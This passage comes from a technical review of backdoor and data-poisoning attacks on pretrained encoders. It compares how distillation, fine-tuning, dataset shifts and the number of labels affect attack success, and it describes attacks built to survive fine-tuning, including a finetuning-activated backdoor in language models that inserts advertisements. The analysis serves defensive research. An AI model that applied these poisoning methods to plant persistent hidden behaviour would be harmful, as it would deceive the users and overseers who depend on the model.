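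A pretrained encoder normally comes without a head, so its user has no original head to push a new one away from. The user could train a linear probe and use it as the original head, but Min and colleagues' results don't establish that this would work.

*Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) offers a different explanation for why backdoors persist. It argues that a backdoored model's loss changes more abruptly with its weights than a clean model's does, and that smoothing the loss removes the backdoor. In Min and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, this method left an average ASR of 15.0%, compared with 43.9% for fine-tuning with a new head, so smoothness may well play a part. The two explanations are compatible, since a method that smooths the loss can also shift the features.

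*Selective Amnesia* (2022) proposes the more drastic step of training the model on randomly labeled images until it forgets both its ordinary task and the trigger, then restoring the ordinary task with a small clean dataset. Random labels guarantee large errors, so by the formula above, the updates are large even for images the model had already learned.

### Training a new encoder by distillation

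Fine-tuning a poisoned encoder starts from weights that contain the trigger response. Distillation can avoid this by training a student network, initialized with random weights, to reproduce the encoder's outputs on clean images. The student starts without a backdoor and could acquire one only if those outputs somehow conveyed the link between the trigger and the target class.

Saha and colleagues tested distillation on MoCo v2 encoders pretrained with 1% of the images poisoned. They used clean images to train a student model to match the backdoored teacher's measure of how similar each image was to a set of reference images in feature space. With 25% of ImageNet-100 as clean data, the average number of triggered images misclassified as the target class fell from 1,683 to 38. The distilled models made 34.5 such errors even without the trigger, so almost none of the backdoor was left.

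Distillation lowered accuracy from 50.1% to 44.6%. With 10% of the data, accuracy was 38.3%, and with 5% it was 32.1%, although false positives stayed low at 45 and 54. Distillation therefore removed the backdoor even with little clean data, but it needed much more to keep the encoder useful.

Han and colleagues compared three starting points for the student, which tests more directly whether the inherited weights matter. They pretrained encoders on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, attacked them with SSL-Backdoor or BadEncoder, and used 5% of the pretraining images, all clean, for the defense. The teacher was a copy of the attacked encoder, fine-tuned on these clean images. The student started with the attacked weights, random weights, or weights from a short "warm-up" pretraining on the clean images.

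For SSL-Backdoor, the average ASR over three downstream datasets fell from 62.0% to 9.3%, 5.9% and 8.9%, respectively. The differences among these three results mean little, because all are close to the average of about 7% expected from random guessing. Fine-tuning the encoder on the clean images, without distillation, had already lowered the ASR to 13.9%, so the teacher had little of the backdoor left to pass on.

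BadEncoder gives a more useful comparison. Its STL-10 results are the easiest to interpret because SVHN classifiers can assign many triggered images to the same class even without a backdoor.

| Encoder | ASR on STL-10 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked, no defense | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| Fine-tuned teacher | 22.5% | 68.9% |
| Student from attacked weights | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| Student from warm-up weights | 12.2% | 67.2% |
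| Student from random weights | 11.9% | 69.1% |

The student that started from the attacked weights kept about as much of the backdoor as its teacher, while the other two ended close to the 10% expected by chance. All three had the same teacher and clean images, so the first student's remaining response to the trigger probably came from the weights it inherited. The evidence is limited to one attack and one downstream dataset, and a difference of 12 points could partly reflect variation between training runs.

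Distillation also reduced CTRL's ASR from 44.1% to 9.7%, but BLTO's fell only from 52.5% to 41.0%. Han and colleagues suggest that BLTO's trigger is so closely tied to ordinary features that the student learns both together. But BLTO's trigger also works on clean encoders, so the student may not have inherited a backdoor. Testing BLTO on a student distilled from a clean teacher would help distinguish these explanations.

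## What happens when the downstream dataset differs from the pretraining data?

Most of the experiments so far used the same dataset for the pretraining images and the labeled downstream images. If an attacker poisons CIFAR-10's trucks and the user then trains a CIFAR-10 classifier, that classifier will have a "truck" class. But a user may want the encoder for a task with other classes or another kind of image, and the attacker can't be sure what that task will be.

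The downstream task may include the target class, only classes similar to it, or nothing related to it. The earlier linear example gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose the target class is Rottweilers, but the user's task has only Dobermans. Let σ be the similarity between the Doberman and Rottweiler directions in feature space, and suppose the trigger resembles Dobermans only because it resembles Rottweilers. A triggered teapot then gets a Doberman score of αρσ, and the classifier outputs "Doberman" when

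$$\alpha\rho\sigma > 1-\alpha$$

With α = 0.65 and ρ = 0.8, the teapot score is 0.35. If σ is 0.7, the Doberman score is 0.36, just above the teapot score, so the classifier outputs "Doberman". If the closest class is wolves, with a σ of 0.4, its score is 0.21 and the classifier still outputs "teapot".

When no class is related to the target, σ is near zero for all of them. The trigger then lowers the teapot's score without raising any other, so the linear model predicts a correct but less confident answer. Real classifiers may do worse, because triggered images often form a tight cluster in feature space and the head has to assign that cluster to some class, even if arbitrarily.

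If the downstream dataset lacks the attacker's target class, the attacker can no longer choose how triggered images are labeled. The attack still causes errors, which is useful to someone who only wants a filter to miss banned images, but much less useful to someone who needs a face-recognition system to output a particular name. An attacker who can query the finished classifier could find out which class triggered images are assigned to, but couldn't choose it. Because attack success rate (ASR) is undefined without a target class, researchers instead measure the loss of accuracy on triggered images.

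### When only similar classes are present

Li and colleagues tested this with CTRL by pretraining a SimCLR encoder on poisoned CIFAR-100 images and training a classifier on CIFAR-10. The classifier correctly labeled 55.7% of clean images but only 20.5% of triggered ones.

Accuracy alone doesn't show which classes the wrong predictions fell into. If the trigger moved a share q of all images into one class and left the rest unaffected, accuracy on triggered images would be 0.1q + 0.557(1 − q), and a q of about 77% would produce the observed 20.5%. Errors scattered over many classes could produce the same figure. There is also no matching result for a clean encoder, although a faint pattern alone is unlikely to lower accuracy by 35 percentage points.

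The researchers describe one case in which the target class, "truck", was missing from the downstream dataset. The classifier tended to label triggered images as "bus", "pickup truck" or "train" instead. These are CIFAR-100 classes, so the encoders were probably pretrained on CIFAR-10. The paper gives no counts, but the pattern matches what the linear example predicts for classes with a high σ.

In Saha and colleagues' thousand-class ImageNet experiment, a Rottweiler trigger also made the classifier label images as other dog breeds, which suggests the same thing. Rottweiler was still one of the classes, so the experiment shows spillover into neighboring classes but doesn't test what happens when the target class is missing. A classifier without a Rottweiler class would probably label many of the same images as Dobermans, though.

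An attacker could exploit this by targeting a broad category. Saha and colleagues chose ten kinds of cat, from tabbies to jaguars, and poisoned a tenth of the images of each, which kept the overall poisoning rate at 0.1%. Five of the ten classes with the most false positives were cats, including the top three: Egyptian cat (1,538), tabby cat (608) and tiger cat (561). The attacker had less control over the exact label, but a downstream task is more likely to include some kind of cat than one particular breed.

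Concentrating the trigger on one class also seems to be an efficient way to reduce overall accuracy. In a separate test on ImageNet-100, Saha and colleagues put the trigger on 5% of the images, chosen at random from all classes. Average accuracy on triggered images was 41.7%, compared with 46.6% for a clean encoder. Their targeted attack on the same pretraining method, MoCo v2, reduced accuracy by about as much with a tenth as many poisoned images (42.5% against 47.0%). With 1% of the images poisoned, all from the target class, accuracy fell to 31.8%. The researchers' explanation is that a patch spread over many classes doesn't become strongly associated with any of them. Since the downstream task included the target class, this comparison doesn't establish how much a targeted attack would reduce accuracy when that class is absent.

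### Attacks that start from the downstream task

SSL-Backdoor and CTRL normally poison a class that is already in the pretraining data. In PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder, the attacker instead picks a downstream task and a target class, then collects a few pictures of that class, called reference images, and uses them to build the poisoned images.

Pretraining then moves the representation of the trigger, or of a specific image the attacker wants misclassified, toward those of the reference images. The attack succeeds if the downstream classifier assigns the reference images to the target class, because it then gives the triggered or targeted images the same label. Both attacks therefore assume some knowledge of the downstream task. But the clean pretraining data doesn't have to contain the target class, since the poisoned images supply it.

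Zhang and colleagues point out that this assumption only requires a CorruptEncoder attacker to choose a class, and the attacker can ignore the rest of the task. They tested one poisoned encoder on three tasks that all included African hunting dogs, and the attack succeeded about 90% of the time on each. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* similarly assumes that the attacker has a particular downstream task in mind and holds reference images of the target class.

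Zhang and colleagues compared four attacks on a MoCo v2 encoder pretrained on 100 ImageNet classes. They trained linear heads on the same classes, on 100 other ImageNet classes, and on datasets of pet breeds and flowers. The attackers added 650 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the pretraining set.

| Attack | Same 100 classes | 100 other classes | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean encoder) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
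| SSL-Backdoor | 5.5% | 14.3% | 4.6% | 1% |
| CTRL | 28.8% | 20.5% | 35.4% | 18% |
| PoisonedEncoder | 76.7% | 53.2% | 45.8% | 44.4% |
| CorruptEncoder | 96.2% | 89.9% | 72.1% | 89% |

A change of dataset therefore doesn't stop a poisoned backdoor if the downstream dataset includes the target class. CorruptEncoder lost between 6 and 24 points, and CTRL did better on pets than on the original classes. But these attackers were unusually well informed. All four attacks used images from the target class of the downstream dataset, and CorruptEncoder's three reference images came from that dataset's test set. Images from elsewhere on the web might resemble the downstream images less.

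The pretraining set made little difference to CorruptEncoder. With MoCo v2, its ASR on the 100 other classes was 93.4% after pretraining on MSCOCO, which contains everyday scenes with many objects, and 93.2% after pretraining on SUN397, which contains images of places.

A weak downstream classifier can be a bigger obstacle. If it misclassifies the reference images, it will also put triggered images in the wrong class. To address this, CorruptEncoder+ also includes poisoned images that pull the reference images closer to other pictures of their class. With five extra reference images and the same total number of poisoned images, the ASR on pets rose from 72.1% to 93.6%.

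In *PoisonedEncoder*, Liu, Jia and Gong (2022) found the same weakness when they attacked individual images in STL-10. The attack succeeded every time for most target classes, but only 11% of the time for "dog" and 56% for "monkey". The classifier was right on only about half of the clean images in those two classes, compared with 71.5% overall.

These results also contradict Dai and colleagues' explanation that PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder failed in their tests because the pretraining data already contained the target class. CorruptEncoder's highest ASR in the table, 96.2%, is for a target class that was already in the pretraining data.

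PoisonedEncoder provides a second counterexample. The original attack targets chosen images, but Liu and colleagues also built a version with a trigger. Each poisoned image in that version joins a triggered picture from another class to a reference picture, much the same layout that Noisy Alignment later used. This triggered version had an average ASR of 96.54% over ten runs with an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier for STL-10. The target class was "airplane", which has thousands of clean images in CIFAR-10.

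Dai and colleagues describe only the version of PoisonedEncoder for chosen images, which would account for its failure in their tests. CorruptEncoder's failure is harder to explain, but Dai and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images, which are far smaller than the ImageNet images Zhang and colleagues used. The smaller size may have made the attack's arrangement of objects and crops less effective.

### Satellite images, faces and traffic signs

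Liu and colleagues also tested tasks whose images look very different from the pretraining data. They attacked encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 or Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small everyday photographs. The downstream tasks were classifying ten types of land in satellite images (EuroSAT) and detecting whether a person is wearing a mask (Facemask). Each trial used one chosen test image and no trigger, so the results are counts out of ten trials.

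| Pretraining set | STL-10 | Facemask | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

An older poisoning method adapted for comparison succeeded at most once in ten trials, so ordinary classifier errors don't explain these results. With pretraining on the full ImageNet, the attack on Facemask still worked in seven of ten trials. EuroSAT seems harder to attack, but ten trials are too few to be confident of the difference between five successes and eight.

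The experiment's design again helped the attackers, who used 50 reference images from the downstream dataset for each attack, so the pretraining data for the EuroSAT test contained poisoned satellite pictures. The experiment shows that an attacker who knows the downstream domain can plant an attack in a general collection of photographs, but not what a backdoor aimed at trucks would do to a satellite classifier.

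This question remains mostly open. Li and colleagues list GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, among their transfer tasks, but their discussion gives figures only for CIFAR. *Poison-then-Hide* includes some results for medical images and other large changes of domain, but those encoders were tampered with. Even a small change of dataset can make tampering fail, as BadEncoder did from STL-10 to CIFAR-10, two similar photo datasets.

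Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues kept the encoder frozen in their tests, so the effect of full fine-tuning is uncertain. If a user fine-tunes the encoder on a task without the target class, no clean images of that class will reinforce the link to the trigger, which might help erase the backdoor. But images from a distant domain may have little in common with the trigger, so training on them might barely change how the encoder represents it. An experiment would have to vary the dataset and the tuning method separately to find out which effect is stronger.

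### Does the trigger still leave a mark after adaptation?

Dai and colleagues come closest to testing adaptation directly, though their aim is to use backdoors as watermarks. The owner of a dataset poisons it, then checks whether someone else's model reacts to the trigger. A reaction would suggest that the model's developer trained on the dataset without permission.

They pretrained encoders on watermarked CIFAR-10 images and adapted them to STL-10 and to ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with 20% of the labeled images. To detect the watermark, they compared how similar the model's outputs were to one another with and without the trigger. For n query images with outputs x₁ to xₙ, the average similarity is

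$$S = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(x_i,x_j)$$

S′ is the same average after adding the trigger to each image, and the watermark signal is Δ = S′ − S. The output can be a feature vector, a list of class probabilities (a soft label) or just the predicted class (a hard label).

The formula contains no target class, so this is not an attack success rate. With hard labels, a pair of images counts as 1 if the predictions match and 0 otherwise. Clean images spread evenly over ten classes match about 10% of the time. If the trigger sends every image to one class, all pairs match and Δ is 0.9, whether that class is "truck" or "golf ball". If it sends half the images to one class and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine, Δ is only about 0.18.

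The table gives Δ averaged over SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam. In the CIFAR-10 columns, the classifier was trained on the same kind of data as the encoder.

| Attack | Soft, CIFAR-10 | Soft, STL-10 | Soft, ImageNette | Hard, CIFAR-10 | Hard, STL-10 | Hard, ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| CTRL | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
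| BLTO | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Noisy Alignment | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

With soft labels, CTRL's signal shrank by more than half, while BLTO's grew. Noisy Alignment's signal was largely preserved on STL-10 but less so on ImageNette. For SimCLR, its signal on ImageNette was about half its CIFAR-10 value. Dai and colleagues conclude that BLTO and Noisy Alignment are the most robust to fine-tuning.

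However, they don't say whether "fine-tuning" changed the encoder, and their accuracy figures suggest that it didn't. On clean CIFAR-10, they report accuracies of 76.3% to 84.6% for the encoder alone, and downstream training changed these by at most 1.4 points. That training used 20% of the dataset, or 10,000 labeled images. Wang and colleagues' fully fine-tuned CIFAR-10 model reached 88.2% with 5,000. The two studies pretrained their encoders differently, so this comparison is only circumstantial evidence that the encoder didn't change, but the adaptation test can't count as proof that a backdoor survives full fine-tuning.

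A frozen encoder can't forget anything, so any change in Δ has to come from the new head, its classes or the query images. This also undermines the explanations Dai and colleagues offer for the results. They say the model quickly forgets CTRL's meaningless pattern, and that it forgets ordinary CIFAR-10 features but keeps BLTO's trigger because that trigger is tied to the target class.

Even if the encoder did change, the data fit these explanations poorly. CTRL's hard-label signal barely moved on STL-10, and with SimCLR it rose from 0.13 to 0.15 on ImageNette. Less confident predictions could explain the fall in the soft-label signal. If a classifier spreads its probabilities over many classes, even clean images get similar outputs, so S rises and Δ falls even when the backdoor is intact.

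BLTO's signal did not always grow either, since its hard-label signal with SimSiam fell from 0.16 to 0.13 on ImageNette. More importantly, SSL-Backdoor's average soft-label signal tripled on the same dataset, even though its trigger is a plain patch that was not optimized to match the target class. Something about ImageNette or the new classifiers may have raised the signal for both attacks.

The adaptation test has no clean encoders for comparison, but another of Dai and colleagues' experiments provides a rough substitute. They ran images with the same triggers through STL-10 classifiers whose encoders were trained only on clean STL-10 images. BLTO's soft-label signal was between −0.02 and 0.04 with these clean encoders, compared with 0.17 to 0.38 with the poisoned CIFAR-10 encoders adapted to STL-10. Noisy Alignment's was at most 0.10, compared with 0.28 to 0.83. Poisoning therefore probably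 caused most of Noisy Alignment's signal. The cause of BLTO's signal is less certain because its trigger also works on clean CIFAR-10 encoders. The right control would be a clean CIFAR-10 encoder with an STL-10 head.

The hard-label figures are difficult to reconcile with the rest of the study. Noisy Alignment's ASR with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, which should give a Δ of about 0.9, but the reported value is 0.24. With MoCo v2, Δ is −0.21, which would mean the trigger made the predictions more varied. The ASR may have been measured with a different classifier, but without knowing this, these values do not reliably show how many images an attacker could redirect.

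The test also covers a smaller change than the dataset names suggest. The target class was "truck". STL-10 has trucks, and one of ImageNette's ten classes is "garbage truck", so both tasks included a class close to the target that the triggered images could be assigned to.

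## Do more labeled images make the backdoor stronger or weaker?

More labeled images made the backdoor stronger in both studies that varied their number with a frozen encoder. They may make it weaker when the whole model is fine-tuned, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. That evidence also doesn't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more weight updates, since training on a larger set for the same number of epochs means more updates.

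### Frozen encoders

Saha and colleagues trained linear heads on their SSL-Backdoor encoders with 1% of the ImageNet-100 labels (about 13 images per class) and with 10% (about 130 per class). The table gives averages over ten pairs of target class and patch, with the 1% result first.

| Pretraining method | False positives on triggered images | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on triggered images |
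|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 461 → 606 | 50.1% → 61.6% | 42.5% → 51.0% |
| BYOL | 1,442 → 1,872 | 61.6% → 72.7% | 38.9% → 40.2% |
| MSF | 830 → 1,491 | 60.1% → 68.4% | 39.6% → 40.6% |

With more labels, false positives rose from 9.3% to 12.2% of the 4,950 non-target images for MoCo v2, from 29.1% to 37.8% for BYOL and from 16.8% to 30.1% for MSF. Clean encoders produced only 13 to 23 false positives with either number of labels, so the increase came from the poisoning. For BYOL and MSF, the trigger also cancelled most of the benefit of the extra labels. The poisoned BYOL encoder gained 11.1 points of accuracy on clean images but only 1.3 on triggered ones, while a clean BYOL encoder gained 13.2 on triggered images. The poisoned MoCo v2 encoder still gained 8.5 points on triggered images, compared with 11.5 on clean ones.

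Li and colleagues found the same trend for CTRL when they varied the number of labeled images from 10 to 50 per class. Across CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam, clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) generally rose with more labels, and both varied less between runs. With SimSiam on CIFAR-10, the ASR was stable at around 75% by 50 labels per class.

The CIFAR-10 part of this test also rules out extra training as the cause. Each labeled set, from 100 to 500 images, fit into one batch, so by default the head got 20 updates regardless of the number of labels. On CIFAR-100, the number of updates would have grown from about 40 to 200.

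### Why a better head is easier to attack

The head estimates the boundaries between classes from its labeled images. When it has only a few, those boundaries depend heavily on which images the user labeled. More labels bring them closer to where the encoder's features separate the classes. In a well-poisoned encoder, triggered images lie on the target class's side, so a more accurate boundary assigns them to the target class more reliably.

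The earlier linear example can show the size of this effect. Let m be the target-class score minus the original class's score for a triggered image, using a head with unlimited labels. Suppose a head trained on n labels per class gets this margin wrong by a normally distributed error with standard deviation s/√n. The probability that it outputs the target class is then

$$P(\text{target}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m\sqrt{n}}{s}\right)$$

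where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α = 0.65 and ρ = 0.8, the scores were 0.52 for "Rottweiler" and 0.35 for "teapot", so m is 0.17. If s is 1, the attack succeeds with 70% of heads trained on 10 labels per class and 89% of those trained on 50. Results also become more consistent from one labeled set to the next, as in the CTRL test.

More labels weaken the backdoor if the encoder has not linked the trigger closely enough to the target. With ρ = 0.3, the margin is −0.155, and the probability falls from 31% to 14%. Jigsaw and RotNet, the two methods that SSL-Backdoor barely affected, fit this pattern. Their poisoned encoders had slightly more false positives than clean ones with 1% of the labels, but slightly fewer with 10% (45.5 against 48.0 for Jigsaw and 31.5 against 35.4 for RotNet). Their accuracy on clean images also rose from about 20% to 35.1% and 40.6%, so a weak classifier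 is a less likely explanation for the attack's failure.

A small, hand-checked labeled set does not protect against the backdoor. With only 13 correctly labeled, trigger-free images per class (1% of the labels), the BYOL classifier still assigned 29.1% of triggered non-target images to the target class. That rate was 8.7 points lower than with 10% of the labels, but only because the smaller set made the classifier worse in general, lowering clean accuracy by 11.1 points.

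### Labels and updates in full fine-tuning

When the encoder's weights can change, the labeled images also determine how much they change. The number of updates is roughly

$$\text{updates} = \frac{\text{epochs} \times \text{labeled images}}{\text{batch size}}$$

so ten times as many images means ten times as many updates unless the user trains for fewer epochs.

Suppose a teapot image containing the trigger starts with a margin of 2 in favor of "Rottweiler", and the attack fails when the margin is negative. The batch size is 100, and each update lowers the margin by 0.004. Every update might count equally, or updates might stop mattering once the model fits its labeled images, because there are no errors left to drive them. For the second possibility, suppose the model fits 500 images after 200 updates and 5,000 images after 800.

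| Labeled images | Epochs | Updates | Final margin if every update counts | Final margin if updates stop mattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 100 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 1,000 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| 500 | 200 | 1,000 | −2.0 | 1.2 |

Under either assumption, the larger set removes the backdoor at equal epochs and the smaller one doesn't. Only the third run, which gives the smaller set the same 1,000 updates as the larger one, can show which assumption is right. If that run removes the backdoor, a user with few labels could train for longer; otherwise, the user needs more images or a different method.

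*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* offers some theoretical support for the importance of updates. For strongly convex losses, it bounds the number of updates needed to remove a backdoor. The bound grows with the strength of the poisoning but has no term for the number of clean images. However, the losses of large networks aren't strongly convex, and a large network may fit a few hundred images in a way that leaves the backdoor intact.

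### Dataset size in supervised classifiers

Sha and colleagues fine-tuned stand-alone classifiers that had learned a backdoor from labeled images, and varied the amount of clean data. Their schedule, super-fine-tuning, repeatedly raises the learning rate to a high peak. For the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on 20% of the training set (10,000 images) reduced the ASR to 4.4%, but with 10% it was still 95.4%.

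5,000 images were enough once the researchers raised the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3, so a shortage of images was not the only cause. With 10% of CIFAR-100, the higher peak lowered Blended's ASR from 98.8% to 0.4%. However, it also reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.9% to 88.1%.

The smaller set may have failed because it allowed too few updates for the learning rate to rise far enough. At a batch size of 256, the ten high-rate epochs contain about 400 updates with 10,000 images and 200 with 5,000. Sha and colleagues set a "number of iterations" to 500 without explaining what it controls. If it is the number of updates the learning rate takes to climb to its peak of 0.1, the rate would reach about 0.08 with the larger set but only 0.04 with the smaller one. With a nominal peak of 0.3, the smaller run would reach 0.12.

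The amount of clean data needed also depends on the attack and the tuning method. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) fine-tuned a backdoored ImageNet classifier at a learning rate of 0.001 and needed about 40% of the clean training set (512,466 images) to remove the backdoor completely while losing at most 2% accuracy.

Both results come from supervised classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about self-supervised encoders. Sha and colleagues did not vary the amount of data for BadEncoder.

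In the related setting of semi-supervised learning, a network trains on labeled and unlabeled images together. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) tested poisoned unlabeled data with 250, 4,000 and 40,000 labels. The attack worked each time but was weakest with 4,000, so adding labels did not consistently strengthen or weaken it. Because the network saw poisoned images throughout training, the test doesn't measure how well later clean training removes a backdoor.

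### A poisoned CLIP encoder

Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (*CleanCLIP*, 2023) ran the most direct test of how the number of labeled images affects the backdoor. They trained CLIP on three million image-caption pairs, 1,500 of which carried a trigger. In three of their four attacks, they also replaced the triggered images' captions with ones naming the target, a banana. They then fully fine-tuned the image encoder on labeled ImageNet images.

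| Labeled images | Images per class | Average ASR | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 0% | 12.7% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0% | 21.9% |
| 50,000 | 50 | About 0% | 41.0% |

With the encoder frozen, a linear head trained on clean ImageNet data had an ASR of 89.8% for the BadNets patch. Full fine-tuning removed this backdoor, which linear probing had left almost intact. But because even the smallest labeled set was enough to remove it, the experiment can't show whether more labels would help. It also doesn't separate the effect of more labels from the effect of more updates. The 50,000-image run had about 7,800 updates, and the 5,000-image run would have had about 790 if it used the same batch size and number of epochs.

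Wang and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with a similar amount of fine-tuning. Their poisoned SimCLR encoders still had attack success rates of 67.6% to 83.2% after full fine-tuning on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with perhaps 600 updates. The number of labels or updates is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

One possible explanation is that the CLIP backdoor was less entangled with the target class. Bansal and colleagues found that triggered images formed their own cluster, while clean pictures of bananas stayed with the other clean images. In encoders trained only on images, triggered images tend to overlap with the target class, which could make the backdoor harder to remove. Differences in datasets and learning rates may also matter.

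More clean data and more updates are not always enough to remove a backdoor. In another experiment, they fine-tuned the BadNets model on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs with CLIP's usual loss for about 15,600 updates. The ASR stayed at 99.8%, though the learning rate was only a tenth of that in the labeled runs. When they added a loss that matches augmented views of each image and each caption separately, the ASR fell to 53.0% with 10,000 pairs, 50.3% with 50,000 and 10.5% with 100,000. For Blended, it fell to 5.9%, 1.7% and 7.2%, so more data didn't consistently help there. These runs used a fixed number of epochs, so the larger datasets also got more updates.

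A backdoor in a tampered encoder can survive fine-tuning on an even larger labeled set. Jin and colleagues fully fine-tuned their tampered encoder on about 600,000 labeled house-number images, and the ASR was still 52% to 58%. They varied the attacker's data but not the user's labeled set, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ASR would have been higher with fewer labeled images.

### An experiment to separate the two effects

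No published study appears to have separated the effect of more labeled images from the effect of more updates on a poisoned self-supervised encoder. A fairly simple experiment would fully fine-tune copies of one poisoned encoder on 500, 5,000 and 50,000 labeled images and measure the ASR after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 updates in each run. Every run would need the same batch size and the same starting weights for the head. A constant learning rate would be best, because a schedule tied to epochs would change with the size of the dataset.

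The share of labeled images from the target class should also stay fixed, since clean images of that class may help preserve the backdoor. A second set of runs could vary that share. Each run would need a clean encoder as a control, and several random draws of the labeled images, because small sets give unstable results.

The researchers should also train a head on the frozen encoder with each labeled set. If more labels strengthen the attack with a frozen encoder but weaken it after full fine-tuning, comparing the two methods at only one number of labels could give a misleading estimate of how much fine-tuning weakens the backdoor.

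## Can a backdoor be built to survive full fine-tuning?

A backdoor can be built to survive full fine-tuning, at least when the attacker controls the encoder's weights and can guess what users will do with the encoder. BadEncoder's backdoor nearly vanished after one epoch of full fine-tuning, but that attack assumes users keep the encoder frozen. Other attackers plan for later training. Some try to make the backdoor hard to erase, while others release a model on which the trigger does nothing and rely on the user's own training on clean data to activate it.

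### Relying on layers that stay frozen

*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced Latent Backdoor, an attack that targets a class the released model doesn't yet have, such as a politician missing from a face-recognition model. The attacker alters the weights so that, at one internal layer, images containing the trigger produce nearly the same output as pictures of that politician. The attacker then restores the original final layer, which has no output for the target class. The backdoor starts working when a user adds the politician as a new class and trains the last few layers.

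As with a frozen encoder, if the user freezes every layer up to and including the altered one, the later layers receive almost identical inputs for triggered images and images of the politician. A classifier that accurately recognizes the politician will therefore label triggered images as the politician too. The attacker can encourage users to freeze these layers by recommending it. The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 96.6% to 100% on digits, traffic signs, faces and irises.

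The attack depended entirely on the user following the advice. In the face model, the backdoor was in the 14th of 16 layers, and the attack success rate fell to 0% once the user tuned any earlier layer. Jin and colleagues cite this as a drop from 99% to 0%, although the 2019 paper gives a starting rate of 100% for faces. Moving the backdoor to an earlier layer made the attack much less effective. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the very large outputs of early layers, which often kept the attacker's optimization from converging.

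### Relying on a rare trigger

*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao et al., 2021) presents NeuBA, an attack that doesn't fix a target class in advance. The attacker trains the encoder to output one fixed feature vector whenever the trigger appears, whatever else the image shows. A new head will assign that vector to some class, and the attacker can find out which by testing the trigger on the finished model. If the attacker plants several triggers whose vectors are far apart, at least one is more likely to lead to the class they want.

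The attack relies on a rare trigger, since training on clean data may have little effect on how the model responds to patterns missing from that data. Text experiments support this. Trigger words that appeared in the fine-tuning data worked much less well than rarer ones, and their attack success rate was below 20% on a spam dataset.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tuned the encoder and head together when they tested NeuBA, although Jin and colleagues group it with attacks that need frozen layers. On three image tasks, the ASR was 100% with both VGG-16, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The tests favored the attacker because every task had only two classes and the researchers reported the best result for each class over several random seeds.

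The attack was also weaker in networks with batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs using statistics of the data. In these networks, all the triggers tended to lead to the same class, so the attacker could no longer choose the target class. The researchers saw the same problem in ResNets, the usual encoders in experiments on poisoned pretraining data.

When Jin and colleagues retested NeuBA, it had no visible effect. On Camelyon17, the tissue dataset, a fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 misclassified 15.7% of triggered images, about the same as its 15.6% error rate on clean images. The result was similar with CLIP, whose vision transformer has no batch normalization, so batch normalization can't fully explain the failure. The original two-class tests may have been easier.

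### Making clean training help the attacker

A more ambitious approach is to make the user's training strengthen the backdoor. *Hibernated Backdoor* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2022) plants a backdoor that stays dormant until someone fine-tunes the model. The attack maximizes the mutual information between the gradients of clean and malicious data, meaning that one gradient reveals as much as possible about the other. The aim is that updates on clean images also help the backdoor. The attacker deliberately creates the gradient overlap in the earlier formula for a training step, which might otherwise occur by accident.

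The Finetuning-Activated Backdoor (FAB), from *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025), instead simulates the user's fine-tuning. While altering a language model, the attacker repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy and adjusts the original so that the copy misbehaves. Another part of the objective keeps the original behaving normally. The attacker also adds random noise to the weights during training so that the attack doesn't depend on one particular way of fine-tuning.

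In its original form, FAB needs no trigger in the input, because fine-tuning itself is the trigger. In one test, Phi-2 showed the planted behavior, inserting an advertisement, in 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning. The rate rose to 65.3% after fine-tuning on a math dataset, 47.2% on a coding dataset and 43.8% on a medical one. It was only 0.6% after fine-tuning on general instructions, perhaps because those examples directly taught the model to answer without advertising. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the attack weakens when the user's task conflicts with the planted behavior, and that the tests covered only models with up to three billion parameters.

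Both methods did poorly when Jin and colleagues retested them on RESISC, a dataset of aerial scenes with 45 classes. After full fine-tuning of a ResNet-50, the ASR was 12.3% for Hibernated Backdoor and 22.4% for an image version of FAB. FAB also wasn't dormant before fine-tuning, when its ASR was 97.3%.

### Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues designed Poison-then-Hide to attack users who retrain every weight. The attacker first fine-tunes several trial copies of an encoder and finds a faint pattern, the trigger, that pushes images toward the target class in the copies but not in the original. The attacker then trains the encoder to do the user's expected task and to respond to the trigger. Finally, the attacker trains the encoder further to suppress that response and releases it as an ordinary pretrained encoder.

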